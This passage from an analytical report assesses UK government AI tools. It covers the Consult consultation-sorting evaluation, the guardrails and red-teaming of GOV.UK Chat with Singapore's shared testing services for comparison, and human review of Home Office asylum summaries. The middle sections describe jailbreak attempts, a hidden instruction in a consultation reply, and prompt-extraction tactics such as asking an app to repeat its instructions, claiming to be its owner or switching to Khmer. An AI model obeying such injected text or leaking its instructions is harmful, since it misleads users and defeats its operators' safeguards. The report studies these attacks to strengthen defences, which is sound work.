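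The government's announcement, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, compares the 83% with the 55%. This comparison is unfair to the people, because Consult had two chances to find a match and each group had one. The fairer figures for Consult are 64% and 69%, although the design still favours Consult in those. It is more useful to know that both groups rejected Consult's themes for about 17% of answers. i.AI could calculate the same figure for DWP from the 17,000 answers that two people reviewed.

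The DWP comparison has another weakness. Its F1 score of 0.710 comes from the first phase and its 0.816 from the second, after the experts had given more feedback on the themes. Results in i.AI's annex suggest that the phase can matter a great deal. i.AI also tested Consult on replies to a campaign that had asked its supporters different questions. In the first phase, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the second, with a single reviewer, Consult scored about 0.86.

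i.AI called these results encouraging, but Consult is unlikely to have become twice as good between the phases. Better themes or different reviewers seem likelier explanations. Whatever the cause, a similar effect could account for some or all of the gap between 0.710 and 0.816. The campaign results also show that Consult does not always win under this design, since the two reviewers agreed slightly more with each other than with Consult, though the confidence intervals overlapped.

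i.AI's own caveats are mostly about subjectivity and about whether early replies resembled later ones. It dealt with the second problem well by checking another 3,400 answers after the consultation closed, on which Consult scored 0.849. But that check also showed reviewers Consult's themes first.

### What blind coding shows

The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, built a tool similar to Consult. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes two ways they tested it. In one, people coded 9,098 answers blind, meaning they chose themes without seeing the tool's answer, and CAT scored an F1 of 0.75 against them. In the other, researchers corrected CAT's themes on 720 other answers, and it scored 0.93.

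The department warns that the second method risks anchoring bias, people's tendency to stay close to the first value they see. Anchoring probably does not explain the whole gap, because the two tests used different questions.

Two of the department's researchers also showed how much difference this can make when no AI is involved. They coded 50 answers separately and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

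κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two other questions from the same survey, each researcher checked a tenth of the answers the other had already coded, and their agreement rose to 0.99. A tenth was only about 20 answers per question, and people may be reluctant to correct a colleague. Still, this suggests that the 73% for Consult should be compared with how often DWP's reviewers would have left another person's themes unchanged. i.AI could measure this by mixing Consult's coding with human coding and not telling the reviewers which is which.

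The Department for Transport also compared CAT with people on questions that they had all coded independently.

| Who coded the answers | Answers | Kappa between people | Kappa between CAT and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid online workers, eight questions | 8,498 | 0.34 to 0.54 | 0.37 to 0.56 |
| Two departmental researchers, one question | 50 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

On all eight questions, CAT agreed with the online workers slightly more than the workers agreed with each other. This is much better evidence than the DWP comparison, because nobody started from CAT's answer. But the researchers agreed with each other much more than with CAT. They had developed the list of themes together, which must have helped them agree, and 50 answers is a small sample. Even so, a tool can be as good as a person with a little training and worse than an experienced researcher. DWP's benchmark of 0.710 may be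 low because the task is subjective, or because some of the 125 reviewers had little practice.

Consult may well be as good as DWP's reviewers, and the results for CAT make that more plausible, but i.AI's evaluation does not show it. A blind test would not have to be large. With 1,000 answers, the margin of error on a figure like 65% is about 3 percentage points. If coding an answer from scratch took a minute, two people could each code all 1,000 in about 17 hours. There is still time to run the test before the 2027 rollout, since i.AI is so far testing Consult on only a small number of live consultations, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult*.

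### Themes that never reach the list

Even a blind test of mapping would not reveal that the approved list leaves out an important theme. Neither Consult nor the reviewer can assign a theme that isn't on the list, and they may agree perfectly on the themes that are.

In Scotland, for example, reviewers marked "Other" 793 times, while Consult, which had the same option, used it 47 times. Some of the reviewers' marks were mistakes, and some were a way to record a negative opinion. But others were for important points that the list lacked, and Makinson and colleagues concluded that Consult was poor at detecting these.

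Consult was only partly responsible for the missing points. The reviewers later found most of them on the longer list of themes that Consult had produced before condensing it, and thought they should have trusted those original themes more. They had also found sign-off exhausting, partly because they feared they could not correct the list after approving it.

DWP's officials started from the long list, which may be why their reviewers found points outside the themes in only 4.5% of answers. i.AI takes this as a sign that the list included all the common themes. That seems fair, although a reviewer who spends 19 seconds on an answer may choose a theme that only roughly fits.

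The sign-off process in Scotland was also a poor way to find missing themes. Officials saw three example answers for each theme, later increased to ten. Those examples can show whether a theme is accurate, but they all come from answers that fit the existing themes. The Department for Transport has its officials read a random sample of answers as well. This is the better method, since CAT found only 124 of the 165 themes that people had identified blind.

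The smaller the sample, the more likely it is to miss a rare theme. For a question with 15 themes that each appear in at least 5% of answers, the department's calculator gives a recommended sample of 120 answers. The chance of missing a particular 5% theme is then 0.95¹²⁰, or about 0.2%. For a theme that appears in 1% of answers, such as a point made by 100 people out of 10,000, the chance is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%.

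The Independent Water Commission (2025) used Consult for answers that followed its questionnaire, while policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and campaign groups. This keeps detailed evidence from being reduced to a crude set of themes, but it also means that a water company could be more certain that a person would read its submission than a customer who filled in the questionnaire could be.

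### Testing for unequal treatment

DWP particularly needed to know whether Consult treated disabled people's answers differently. To find out, i.AI compared the reviewers' changes for people who said they had a health condition or disability with those for people who did not.

| Health condition or disability | Point outside the listed themes | Reviewer changed Consult's themes | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
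| Yes | 4.41% | 27.0% | 0.819 |
| No | 4.39% | 27.6% | 0.815 |
| Prefer not to say | 5.80% | 25.8% | 0.808 |

The results for disabled and non-disabled people are almost the same. The higher rate of missing points among people who preferred not to say whether they were disabled is statistically significant (p = 0.00007), but with so many answers even a trivial difference would be. i.AI therefore relied on Cramér's V, which measures the size of an effect. For a comparison with two outcomes, V = √(χ²/n), where χ² measures how far the results depart from what equal rates would produce and n is the number of answers. V was 0.02, below the 0.1 at which researchers conventionally call an effect small.

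This is a reasonable check for a broad difference, but V can be low even when a small group is seriously harmed. Suppose 1% of the answers came from people with learning disabilities, and the themes missed their points three times as often as everyone else's (13.2% instead of 4.4%). V would be only about 0.04. Asking people only whether they have a disability would not reveal the problem either, because the results for this group would be averaged with those for everyone who has a bad back or asthma. i.AI should report the rates for smaller groups whenever it has the data, even if the overall effect looks negligible.

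Anchoring can also hide bias in this test. If Consult misread answers in unusual English and the reviewers accepted its reading, the F1 scores would still look equal. i.AI found no evidence of bias by disability status, but the test could have missed bias if Consult and the reviewers made the same errors.

The Department for Transport ran a broader test on 3,612 answers that people had coded blind. It used a regression to estimate how age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and main language affected CAT's F1 score. Together, these characteristics explained almost none of the variation in the score. CAT scored 0.01 lower on answers from people whose main language was not English, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

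But the department had recruited these people through Prolific, a website for paid research, so they were probably comfortable with written English and computers. Only 11 were aged 70 or over. The test provides little evidence about people such as an elderly man who dictates his reply to a neighbour, whose views a consultation can most easily overlook.

### Trials of other tools

The government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* tells evaluators to consider an experiment first and rule it out only if it is not feasible or appropriate. For Consult, an experiment could randomly assign some policy teams to use the tool and others to work without it, and compare how long they took and how good their summaries were. The Incubator for AI (i.AI) recommends this guidance in *i.AI's approach to evaluation*, but its main evaluations of Consult had no such control group.

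The published evidence on i.AI's other tools is thinner. By June 2026 i.AI listed five evaluations on its site, four of them about Consult. It covered Caddy, an assistant for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice, and Redbox, a chatbot for civil servants, only in blog posts. The list did not include Minute, which writes up meetings. Other bodies may have published their own trials. For example, the Department for Business and Trade's *Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (2025) describes a trial of the department's own version of Redbox. The trial began with an exploratory phase.

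i.AI stopped developing Redbox in 2025, after more than 6,000 civil servants had used it. The government's explanation was that products such as Microsoft Copilot now did a similar job, often as part of software deals that departments already had. So a tool can do well against a person and still not be worth keeping if a department can get something similar from a supplier.

AI labs seldom publish anything like the DWP evaluation, in which a customer's staff test a tool on their own work. A department could learn more about sorting consultation replies from that evaluation than from a system card. But the labs' uplift studies are better designed in one respect, because they include people who work without the model. i.AI could add such a group and keep its realistic setting.

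The fifth evaluation on i.AI's list covers Extract, which turns planning documents into digital records. i.AI analysed more than 400 records and did user research with over 30 local planning authorities. It estimated that Extract could roughly halve the time authorities spend creating records, but concluded that the tool was not suitable as an automated solution. Extract often produced a good draft, which a user then had to check and correct. i.AI published the evaluation in May 2026, and by mid-June had made Extract available to every local planning authority in England.

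## Attack testing and guardrails

The people who tested Consult and Extract wanted the tools to give correct results. A public chatbot will also have users who want it to fail, some out of curiosity and others to get a screenshot of a government service producing something offensive. So the team has to attack the tool before release, or find others to do it.

### What an attacker can get out of an application

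A lab's red team mostly tests whether a model will help with serious crimes. For example, Anthropic designed Claude Fable 5's safeguards to block requests for help with breaking into computers or stealing login details. There is no reason to expect these safeguards to stop a user from getting GOV.UK Chat to endorse a political party or give personal tax advice as though it were official. A lab may accept some of this from its own chatbot, but the same answers from a government chatbot could mislead people or embarrass ministers.

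An application may also contain information that the bare model does not, such as a confidential system prompt, internal documents or records about people. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which oversees the country's digital industries, points out in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) that generic benchmarks cannot cover leaks of this information, because each tool has access to different data. A tool that searches case files has much more to leak than GOV.UK Chat, which answers from public pages.

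Users can type hostile instructions into a tool, or someone can hide them in material that the tool reads. GOV.UK Chat is fairly safe from hidden instructions because civil servants control the pages it searches. Consult is more exposed because anyone can reply to a consultation. A campaigner could, for example, add a line telling the model to assign their reply to every theme. i.AI's evaluation measured how well Consult sorted ordinary replies, so it provides little evidence of how Consult would handle a reply containing hidden instructions.

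### How GOV.UK Chat screens a conversation

Four checks protect GOV.UK Chat:

1. Software looks for common patterns of personal data. It treats 16 digits in a row as a card number, for example, and rejects the question.
2. A model reads the question and returns "pass" or "fail", depending on whether it looks like a jailbreak attempt.
3. The router chooses the type of response, so a request for personal advice does not get an ordinary answer.
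4. Once the tool has drafted an answer, a model compares the draft with a numbered list of rules and returns the numbers of any that it breaks. The rules cover things like personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric.

The pattern search is quick and predictable, but it cannot recognise "my son has epilepsy" as personal data. The Government Digital Service expects the check on the answer to catch most of the personal data that the search misses.

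Another advantage of checking the answer is that a paragraph of political rhetoric looks much the same however the attacker phrased the question. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* explains that both the jailbreak check and the answer check are extra calls to an LLM. In October 2025 the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, sorted the questions, wrote the answers and helped check them. Wording that causes the model to make mistakes in one of these tasks may also cause mistakes in another.

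How much protection a second check adds depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. Suppose each check misses 5% of attacks. If the misses are unrelated, only 0.25% of attacks get past both (0.05 × 0.05), but if both checks miss the same attacks, 5% get through and the second check adds nothing. GDS could measure the overlap by switching off one check at a time and repeating the same attacks.

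### A check built to meet a deadline

GDS added the check on the answer because red-teamers found problems that the team did not think it could fix by rewording the model's instructions. GDS's *Output guardrails* (July 2024), a short engineering note, describes how the team chose a design.

| Design | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model call for each rule | Flexible, and easy to see which rule blocked an answer | Slower and more expensive, and more likely to reach the supplier's usage limits |
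| One call that covers every rule | Faster and cheaper | A long, complex prompt may fail, and the reason for a block is harder to see |
| A model fine-tuned for the job | Accurate and tailored to the service | Needs many examples, retraining and extra spending on each use |

GDS chose the single call, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, because GDS needed to leave enough time for testing before a live pilot. The single call had also scored well for accuracy in tests. But the team had done only preliminary work on fine-tuning, so it accepted that it would have no proper comparison. It also put off studying whether the order of the rules in the prompt affected the result.

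The team was particularly concerned about false positives, where the check blocks a good answer. It considered missed blocks "acceptable in a closed pilot". The small share of attacks in GDS's two public pilots helps to explain this. Users asked 26,508 questions, of which 508, or about 1.9%, were jailbreak attempts. A check that was wrong 1% of the time on both attacks and ordinary questions would leave 260 ordinary questions unanswered and let about five attacks succeed.

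Five successes among invited users may cause no trouble, but once the tool is public, a single success could lead to a newspaper story. GOV.UK Chat opened to all users of the GOV.UK app in March 2026, and GDS's documentation from April still describes one call that checks the answer against all the rules. GDS chose this design "in the first instance" to meet a pilot deadline, and seems to have kept it for the public release. It may well be good enough, because the models have improved and GDS has had two pilots to adjust the rules. But the reason for tolerating missed blocks no longer applies, and GDS has not published a miss rate for the current check.

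The design also makes the tool feel slower, because the check has to read the whole draft before users can see any of it. The Government Digital Service (GDS) would like to show the start of an answer while the model is still writing the rest. Users liked this in tests, but GDS expects the redesign to take substantial work. Checking each sentence separately would be quicker but could miss an answer that is harmful only as a whole.

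Government services are supposed to make their source code open, and GDS has published most of GOV.UK Chat's code but not its prompts. *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) says GDS withheld them because jailbreak testing had shown that access to the prompts would give an attacker "a significant advantage", and because they contain inflammatory examples of what the tool must not write. The decision is reasonable, but attackers can sometimes get a model to reveal its prompt, so GDS should assume that the prompts will leak eventually and test the tool against people who have read them. GDS can do this easily by giving the prompts to government testers.

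### Who attacked it

Officials from across government first attacked the tool in 2023, before the public had used it. They found some weaknesses, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) added safeguards, though its lead data scientist, Matthew Gregory, told a reader of the GDS blog that he thought the model was already "quite robust". By the next pilot, in November 2024, GDS had brought in specialists from i.AI and the AI Security Institute. It acknowledged that internal testers had got the tool to produce inappropriate output and that jailbreaking "remains a possibility".

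An official who knows the benefits system can tell when the tool has drifted into giving advice, but probably knows only the tricks that circulate online, while the AI Security Institute's staff attack models for a living. GDS also had the tool tested for jailbreaks as part of an IT Health Check, a standard government security test, completed in September 2025. The testers and the institute both found the tool resilient overall, but warned that nobody could guarantee it would resist every attack.

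In a written answer on 9 March 2026, the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords that GDS had worked with the AI Security Institute and Anthropic "to implement guardrails" and to carry out red-teaming. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reproduces the answer, also includes her statement that the tool prevented every attempt to get round its safeguards in the October 2025 pilot. GDS's public record of the tool describes Anthropic's role more modestly, as general advice and engineering support.

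It makes sense to involve the supplier, because Anthropic knows how its models fail and has seen far more attacks than GDS has. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since GDS can change supplier and Anthropic could lose a prominent customer if testing revealed a serious failure. In another answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), Lloyd explained that GDS had considered several companies' models and had used OpenAI's in earlier versions.

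The AI Security Institute has no such interest, but it helped with the guardrails, and people who have worked on a defence tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind when they built it. Until July 2026 it was also part of the same department as GDS. Lloyd told the Lords that GDS relies on "independent evaluation" but did not name the evaluator. The simplest improvement would be a final attack by people who had no part in building the guardrails, with the findings published. Anthropic could still help fix any weaknesses found.

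### What 508 failed attempts can show

GDS reported that its guardrails stopped all 508 jailbreak attempts in the two pilots. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (3/508), by the 3/n rule for tests with no failures. At the pilots' rate of attack, a million questions would include about 19,000 attempts, and up to about 110 of them could succeed.

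The true limit is probably higher because the attempts were almost certainly not independent. People who fail often reword the same idea and try again. If 50 people made about ten attempts each, GDS may have evidence from closer to 50 independent attacks than 500, which would raise the limit to 6%.

The total of 508 attempts also combines different versions of the tool. The website pilot began on OpenAI's models, according to GDS's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024), whereas the app pilot in October 2025 used Claude. GDS has not published how many attempts came from each pilot. If the attempts were split between the pilots in the same proportion as the questions asked, only about 51 came from the app pilot. Lloyd's assurance about that pilot would then be compatible with a success rate of up to 6%, even if every attempt was independent.

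How GDS identified the attempts matters even more, but it has not explained this. If it counted only the messages its guardrails flagged, the score is perfect by definition, because any attack the guardrails missed would not be among the 508. GDS also monitors conversations and reviews logs, so it may have looked for attacks that got through. It could check by having people read a random sample of the answers that no guardrail blocked. If they read 1,000 and found no successful attack, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 80 answers across both pilots. GDS read more answers than that during the pilots, but mainly to judge their quality. The 1,338 it reviewed from the app were all answers to in-scope questions, so they may have left out answers to attacks.

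Even a careful count would cover only the people who took part. GDS found the website users through its business pages and the app users through Apple's testing system. Most of them presumably wanted an answer about VAT or childcare, and quickly lost interest if they tried anything else.

Skilled attackers do much better. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing, found that every system the institute tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass. Over successive models, the time its red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests, rose from minutes to several hours, Computer Weekly reported.

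That improvement may not help GOV.UK Chat much. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that getting round the safeguards takes about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. Labs have concentrated on the most dangerous requests, but most of what would embarrass GDS is in the less protected category, so GDS has to rely mainly on its own guardrails there. Davies also found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). GDS therefore can't assume that upgrading to a more capable model will make the tool harder to attack.

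The institute's assessment of GOV.UK Chat is better evidence than the volunteers' 508 attempts because specialists carried it out. It would be even more useful if GDS published how long the specialists spent and whether they ever got a bad answer. For example, the public would learn much more from a report that specialists needed nine hours to get one bad answer than from a perfect score against volunteers.

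### Singapore's shared services

GovTech provides defences like these, so Singapore's agencies do not each have to build their own. In *What is Responsible AI?* (2025), GovTech tells agencies to test an application with Litmus and add Sentinel's guardrails before launching it.

An agency can connect Litmus to its automated process for releasing software, so that the tests run again whenever someone changes the tool. Red-teaming by people is too slow and expensive to repeat after every small edit to a prompt. GovTech's *Litmus*, a page last updated in May 2025, describes the service as a proof of concept, so some Singaporean tools may not have been through it.

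Sentinel works while people are using the tool. The agency's software sends it a question or a draft answer, and Sentinel runs whichever guardrails the agency has chosen. In 2025 GovTech offered it only to public officers and government applications, as a closed beta with this list:

| Guardrail | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| LionGuard | Offensive or unsafe language, as people in Singapore would understand it |
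| PromptGuard | Jailbreaks and other hostile instructions in the question |
| Off-Topic | Questions outside the tool's remit |
| Cloak | Personal data in the question or the answer |
| System-Prompt-Leakage (planned) | Answers that reveal the tool's instructions |

Agencies can set how confident a guardrail must be before it blocks something. This is sensible, because a service for victims of domestic violence has to accept descriptions of abuse that a school homework tool should probably block. But it also means two agencies using Sentinel can have quite different levels of protection.

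LionGuard 2, the current version of the language filter, covers English (including Singlish), Chinese, Malay and some Tamil. Its overall F1 score is 87%, up from 58.4% for the first version, according to Thian in *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs*. It matched or beat 16 other filters, including those of OpenAI and Amazon, though it was slightly behind commercial products in Tamil. Its F1 score was 88% in Chinese and 78% in Malay. If it misses harmful text as often as it flags harmless text, the Malay score means it misses about 22% of harmful text and about 22% of what it flags is harmless.

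GovTech built LionGuard 2 as a small classifier trained partly on real comments by Singaporeans, whereas GDS asks a general-purpose LLM to apply written rules. The classifier is cheaper, faster and harder to manipulate, because it sorts text into categories and does not follow instructions. But GDS can add a rule by writing a sentence, while GovTech would need new examples and would have to retrain its classifier. A team with enough money and time could use both.

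### The starter kit and the challenge

IMDA's starter kit, published in January 2026, is voluntary and meant for companies as well as public bodies. A team first works out which of five risks apply to its tool (inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and hostile prompts) and sets a threshold for each. It then tests the whole tool as a user would experience it, and examines individual parts when the results are poor. If a chatbot reveals a customer's address, for example, testing the parts can show whether the fault lies in the instructions or in a filter.

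The kit also has teams check that the tool still gives helpful answers. IMDA leaves the pass mark to each organisation because a medical tool needs a different standard from a general enquiry service. This is fair, but a team under pressure to launch can choose a low pass mark. The advice to set pass marks before testing reduces that risk.

AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes how two specialist companies, PRISM Eval and Guardrails AI, tested the public chatbot of Singapore's Changi Airport by attacking it and simulating conversations with it. The companies found no standard benchmark for how robust such a chatbot should be, so they had little to compare their results with. The platform underneath the chatbot also changed halfway through the test.

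In 2026 IMDA invited more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries to try to extract secret text from simulated applications. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports early findings that simple tactics sometimes worked, such as asking an application to repeat its instructions or claiming to be its owner. IMDA deliberately gave some of the applications weak security, so their failures do not indicate how often real government tools leak.

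An application might protect its secret when asked once and reveal it when asked again in the same words. If an attack works 5% of the time, a tester who tries it once will probably record that the tool passed. Twenty tries would expose the weakness about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), and 59 tries would expose it about 95% of the time.

One participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get the secret out of an application in English, but a single simple question in Khmer worked immediately. One person's experience cannot show how large the gap usually is, but it is a good reason to attack a tool in every language its users are likely to try, including those it does not officially support. GDS has not reported whether any of its 508 attempts were in Welsh, Polish or Urdu.

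### One shared service or many separate exercises

Britain leaves most testing to the department that owns the tool. When a peer asked about testing standards for public-sector AI, Lloyd replied on 8 April by listing guidance, a cross-government testing framework and the standard that all GOV.UK services must meet (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). She did not mention a shared service that runs the tests. GDS could call on i.AI and the AI Security Institute for its most prominent product, but a small regulator with a chatbot for its licence holders may have to run its own attack tests or pay someone else to do it.

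A service like Litmus suits that regulator much better. When testers find a new attack on one agency's tool, GovTech can add it to the tests for all the others. Agencies can also compare their results. But if many agencies rely on Sentinel, an attack that gets past it may work on all of them at once. Standard tests also miss faults that depend on what a tool is for. Litmus might detect an insult in any application, but someone who knows immigration law has to judge whether an answer about visas has turned into legal advice. For reasons like this, GDS had content designers and legal advisers help shape its guardrails, and a shared service cannot easily replace them.

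It makes sense to run shared automated tests on every tool after every change, and to have people who know the service attack the tool before release. The few specialists in government could then concentrate on tools that hold sensitive data or are open to everyone.

Labs put far more effort into this than either government has described. Before releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic ran a public bounty programme, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find. It drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, or about 36 seconds per attempt, so many must have been automated or very quick. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but two methods worked on particular, simpler tasks, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. A tool with flaws this rare would almost certainly have had a perfect score in GDS's pilots, because at two successes per 100,000 attempts,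 the expected number in the pilots' 508 attempts is about 0.01.

Labs also give their testers deeper access. CyberScoop reported that in 2025 OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with the guardrails removed and its internal policy guidance. Testers can use the unguarded models to see whether the model itself resists an attack or only a filter stops it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* also concludes that government testers are more effective when they have more access. GDS can offer most of this for its own tool, because it controls the prompts, the router and the rules, but it cannot give testers access to the inside of Anthropic's model.

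This effort has not made the labs' models secure against everyone. Within days of Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have broken its safeguards, which Anthropic disputed (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords said that the AI Security Institute had found ways round the model's guardrails before the launch and that Anthropic had released it anyway (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). At GDS, as at Anthropic, a red team's findings help only if someone has the authority to delay the release and is willing to use it.

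A government team's choice of model also greatly affects how much protection it starts with. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack FAR.AI ran, with no universal jailbreak found for less than about $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both failed, and the estimated cost differed more than a hundredfold between the strongest and weakest models.

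America.gov runs on Grok and Gemini. It may use different versions of those models, and its own guardrails may be strong, but the officials responsible for it have more reason than GDS to test those guardrails hard. FAR.AI's measure would suit them well, because a team that knows how much it costs to break its tool can judge whether anyone is likely to try, and can see whether each change raises or lowers that cost.

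## Human review as a safeguard

GOV.UK Chat depends heavily on its guardrails because nobody reads an answer before the user does. When officials use a tool, the government can add another safeguard by having a person review the output before it has any effect. Engineers and ministers call this a "human in the loop". This review is the Home Office's main defence of the two AI tools its asylum caseworkers use.

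### The argument and its conditions

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The tool only assists and does not decide anything.
2. A trained person checks its output before making the decision.
3. That person notices the errors that matter and corrects them.
4. Therefore the tool's errors do not reach the citizen.

Departments tend to state the first two premises and assume the third. But the first gives less protection than it seems to, because a tool can change a decision without making it. If a summary leaves out an arrest, the caseworker still makes the decision, but she may refuse a claim she would otherwise have granted.

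The third premise is quantitative. If f is the share of outputs with a fault and c is the share of those faults that reviewers catch, the share of all outputs that are faulty and get past review is f × (1 − c). Suppose a tool writes 10,000 summaries and 9% are faulty. Reviewers who catch 80% of the 900 faulty summaries let 180 through, and reviewers who catch 95% let 45 through. Many of those will do no harm, because the fault is minor or other evidence settles the case. Still, a department needs some estimate of c before it can say that the safeguard works.

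Reviewers will catch few faults unless they have enough time and can see the original material alongside the tool's version. They also need to be free to disagree. If rejecting the output takes a written justification and accepting it takes one click, tired reviewers will accept it. The department also needs a record of what reviewers corrected. Without one, it cannot tell whether corrections are rare because the tool is good or because reviewers are not checking.

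### The two asylum tools

Asylum Case Summarisation writes short summaries of asylum interview transcripts, which can be more than 50 pages long. Asylum Policy Search is a chat interface that finds and summarises relevant passages in the Home Office's country notes. A caseworker might ask it whether the police in a certain country protect people from gangs.

The trade publication Computing, in *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*, describes the summariser as developed by the Home Office itself. A company called Methods Analytics helped the department, according to Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), which cites a LinkedIn post by the company. Open Rights Group is a British digital rights organisation that campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions. It says both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud service, although no published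 government document names the model.

The policy search tool reached all asylum caseworkers in July 2025. That November, the minister responsible, Alex Norris, told Parliament that the summariser would follow in the new year (Norris (2025), in *Asylum*), and it went live on 27 April 2026.

### What the pilot could show

The Home Office tried both tools on a small scale between May and December 2024 and published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Caseworkers who had summaries reviewed interview transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster than a comparison group. The policy search tool saved another 37 minutes per case. These figures are rough because the caseworkers logged their own times and the department chose offices based on their availability.

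Technical specialists read every summary before any caseworker used it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. This was the right way to protect applicants during a trial, but it meant the pilot could not show whether caseworkers would have noticed the faults themselves.

The finding on decision quality has the same problem. Home Office assessors reviewed a sample of decisions and judged similar proportions sound with and without the tool. None of the faults they found related to the summaries. This is good evidence that summaries do little harm once specialists have removed the bad ones, but specialists have not screened caseworkers' summaries since the rollout.

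In the evaluation's survey, 23% of users, almost certainly six of the 26 who replied, were not fully confident in the summaries. Human review needs some doubt to work, because a caseworker who does not quite trust a summary is more likely to open the transcript. The other 20 users may therefore be a greater concern than these six, although critics cite the 23% as a mark against the tool.

The evaluators asked about over-reliance in 11 interviews after the second phase, and no interviewee felt that a summary had influenced their decision. This is weak evidence against over-reliance because people are poor judges of what has influenced them. A caseworker who didn't know a summary had left something out would give the same answer.

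The pilot version also made checking slow because its summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple. A caseworker might have to search 50 pages to check one sentence about a threat. The evaluation recommended that the Home Office fix the tools' known limitations before a full rollout, but the department has not published an evaluation of the version now in use.

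The policy search tool should be easier to check. Caseworkers said it gave enough information and references for 82% of queries, and the Home Office says caseworkers still have to open the full country note. Only two of the 39 people who answered that survey (5%) said they were not confident in the tool's accuracy. However, a mistake in this tool could do more damage than a bad interview summary, which affects one applicant, because the same misreading of a country note could recur in other cases from that country.

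### Errors after the rollout

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, draws on six months of parliamentary questions, ministers' letters and freedom of information requests. The live error rates come from the Home Office's own experts, who checked 203 summaries between April and July. Of these, 139 passed, 45 failed and 19 are unexplained. Any summary that an expert fails or flags gets a second review. Of the 56 summaries reviewed again, 30 failed the second review.

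| | Pilot, 2024 | Live use, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All, before caseworkers saw them | 203, or about 0.3% by Open Rights Group's estimate |
| What counted as a failure | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for getting to know the case, or a score of 2 or below for consistency |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22% at the first check, 15% after the second |

Open Rights Group calls the live rates "significantly higher" than the pilot's, according to *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, published by the Electronic Immigration Network (EIN), a legal information service. That is probably right, but the evidence is less clear than it looks because the 15% comes from only 203 summaries. The margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the true rate could be as low as 10%.

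The two checks also used different standards. The live marking form has five criteria, one of which is whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a blog post that quotes the department's replies, reports that a poor score on that criterion cannot fail a summary. An expert could still fail a summary with a serious gap by marking it as not useful. But the live check may well pass some summaries with omissions that the pilot's specialists would have rejected, in which case 15% is too low.

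The 0.3% is also an estimate. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote, so Open Rights Group divided the 203 checked summaries by about 70,000, its estimate of the cases handled in those four months. If caseworkers used the tool in only 20,000 cases, the experts checked about 1% of the summaries.

Expert checks on this scale cannot protect individual applicants. A 0.3% sample of 10,000 summaries is 30. If 9% of the summaries are faulty, the experts could expect to find about three of the 900 faulty ones, and caseworkers would have to catch the other 897. If 22% are faulty, the experts could expect to find six or seven of 2,200.

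Sampling is much better at measuring the overall error rate, because precision depends mainly on the number of summaries checked and very little on their share of the total. A sample of 203 is enough to show that errors are common but far too small to show who is most affected. A nationality that made up 5% of claims would contribute about ten summaries, so the error rate could be twice as high for that group without anyone noticing. The pilot evaluation had recommended monitoring for differences between groups, because the trials were too small to test for them.

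Caseworkers can report a bad summary by email, but they sent only seven reports in four months. If the tool wrote about 70,000 summaries and 15% were faulty, that is one report for every 1,500 faulty summaries. Illingworth points out that voluntary channels always under-report, so the seven reports are weak evidence of the summaries' quality. Many caseworkers may have spotted a mistake and used the transcript instead. Even so, the department has no usable record of what its reviewers corrected.

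The policy search tool gets even less checking. In April the Home Office told Parliament that experts were still testing it. By August, Norris's successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped.

### The Home Office's answer

The department regards the caseworker as the safeguard. Caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes about an applicant before they decide, according to Norris (2026), in *Asylum*. Monthly quality checks on interviews and decisions then cover whether the caseworker considered every document. Norris pointed to these checks in a June letter to the Labour MP Bell Ribeiro-Addy, and Turley confirmed the arrangement in August.

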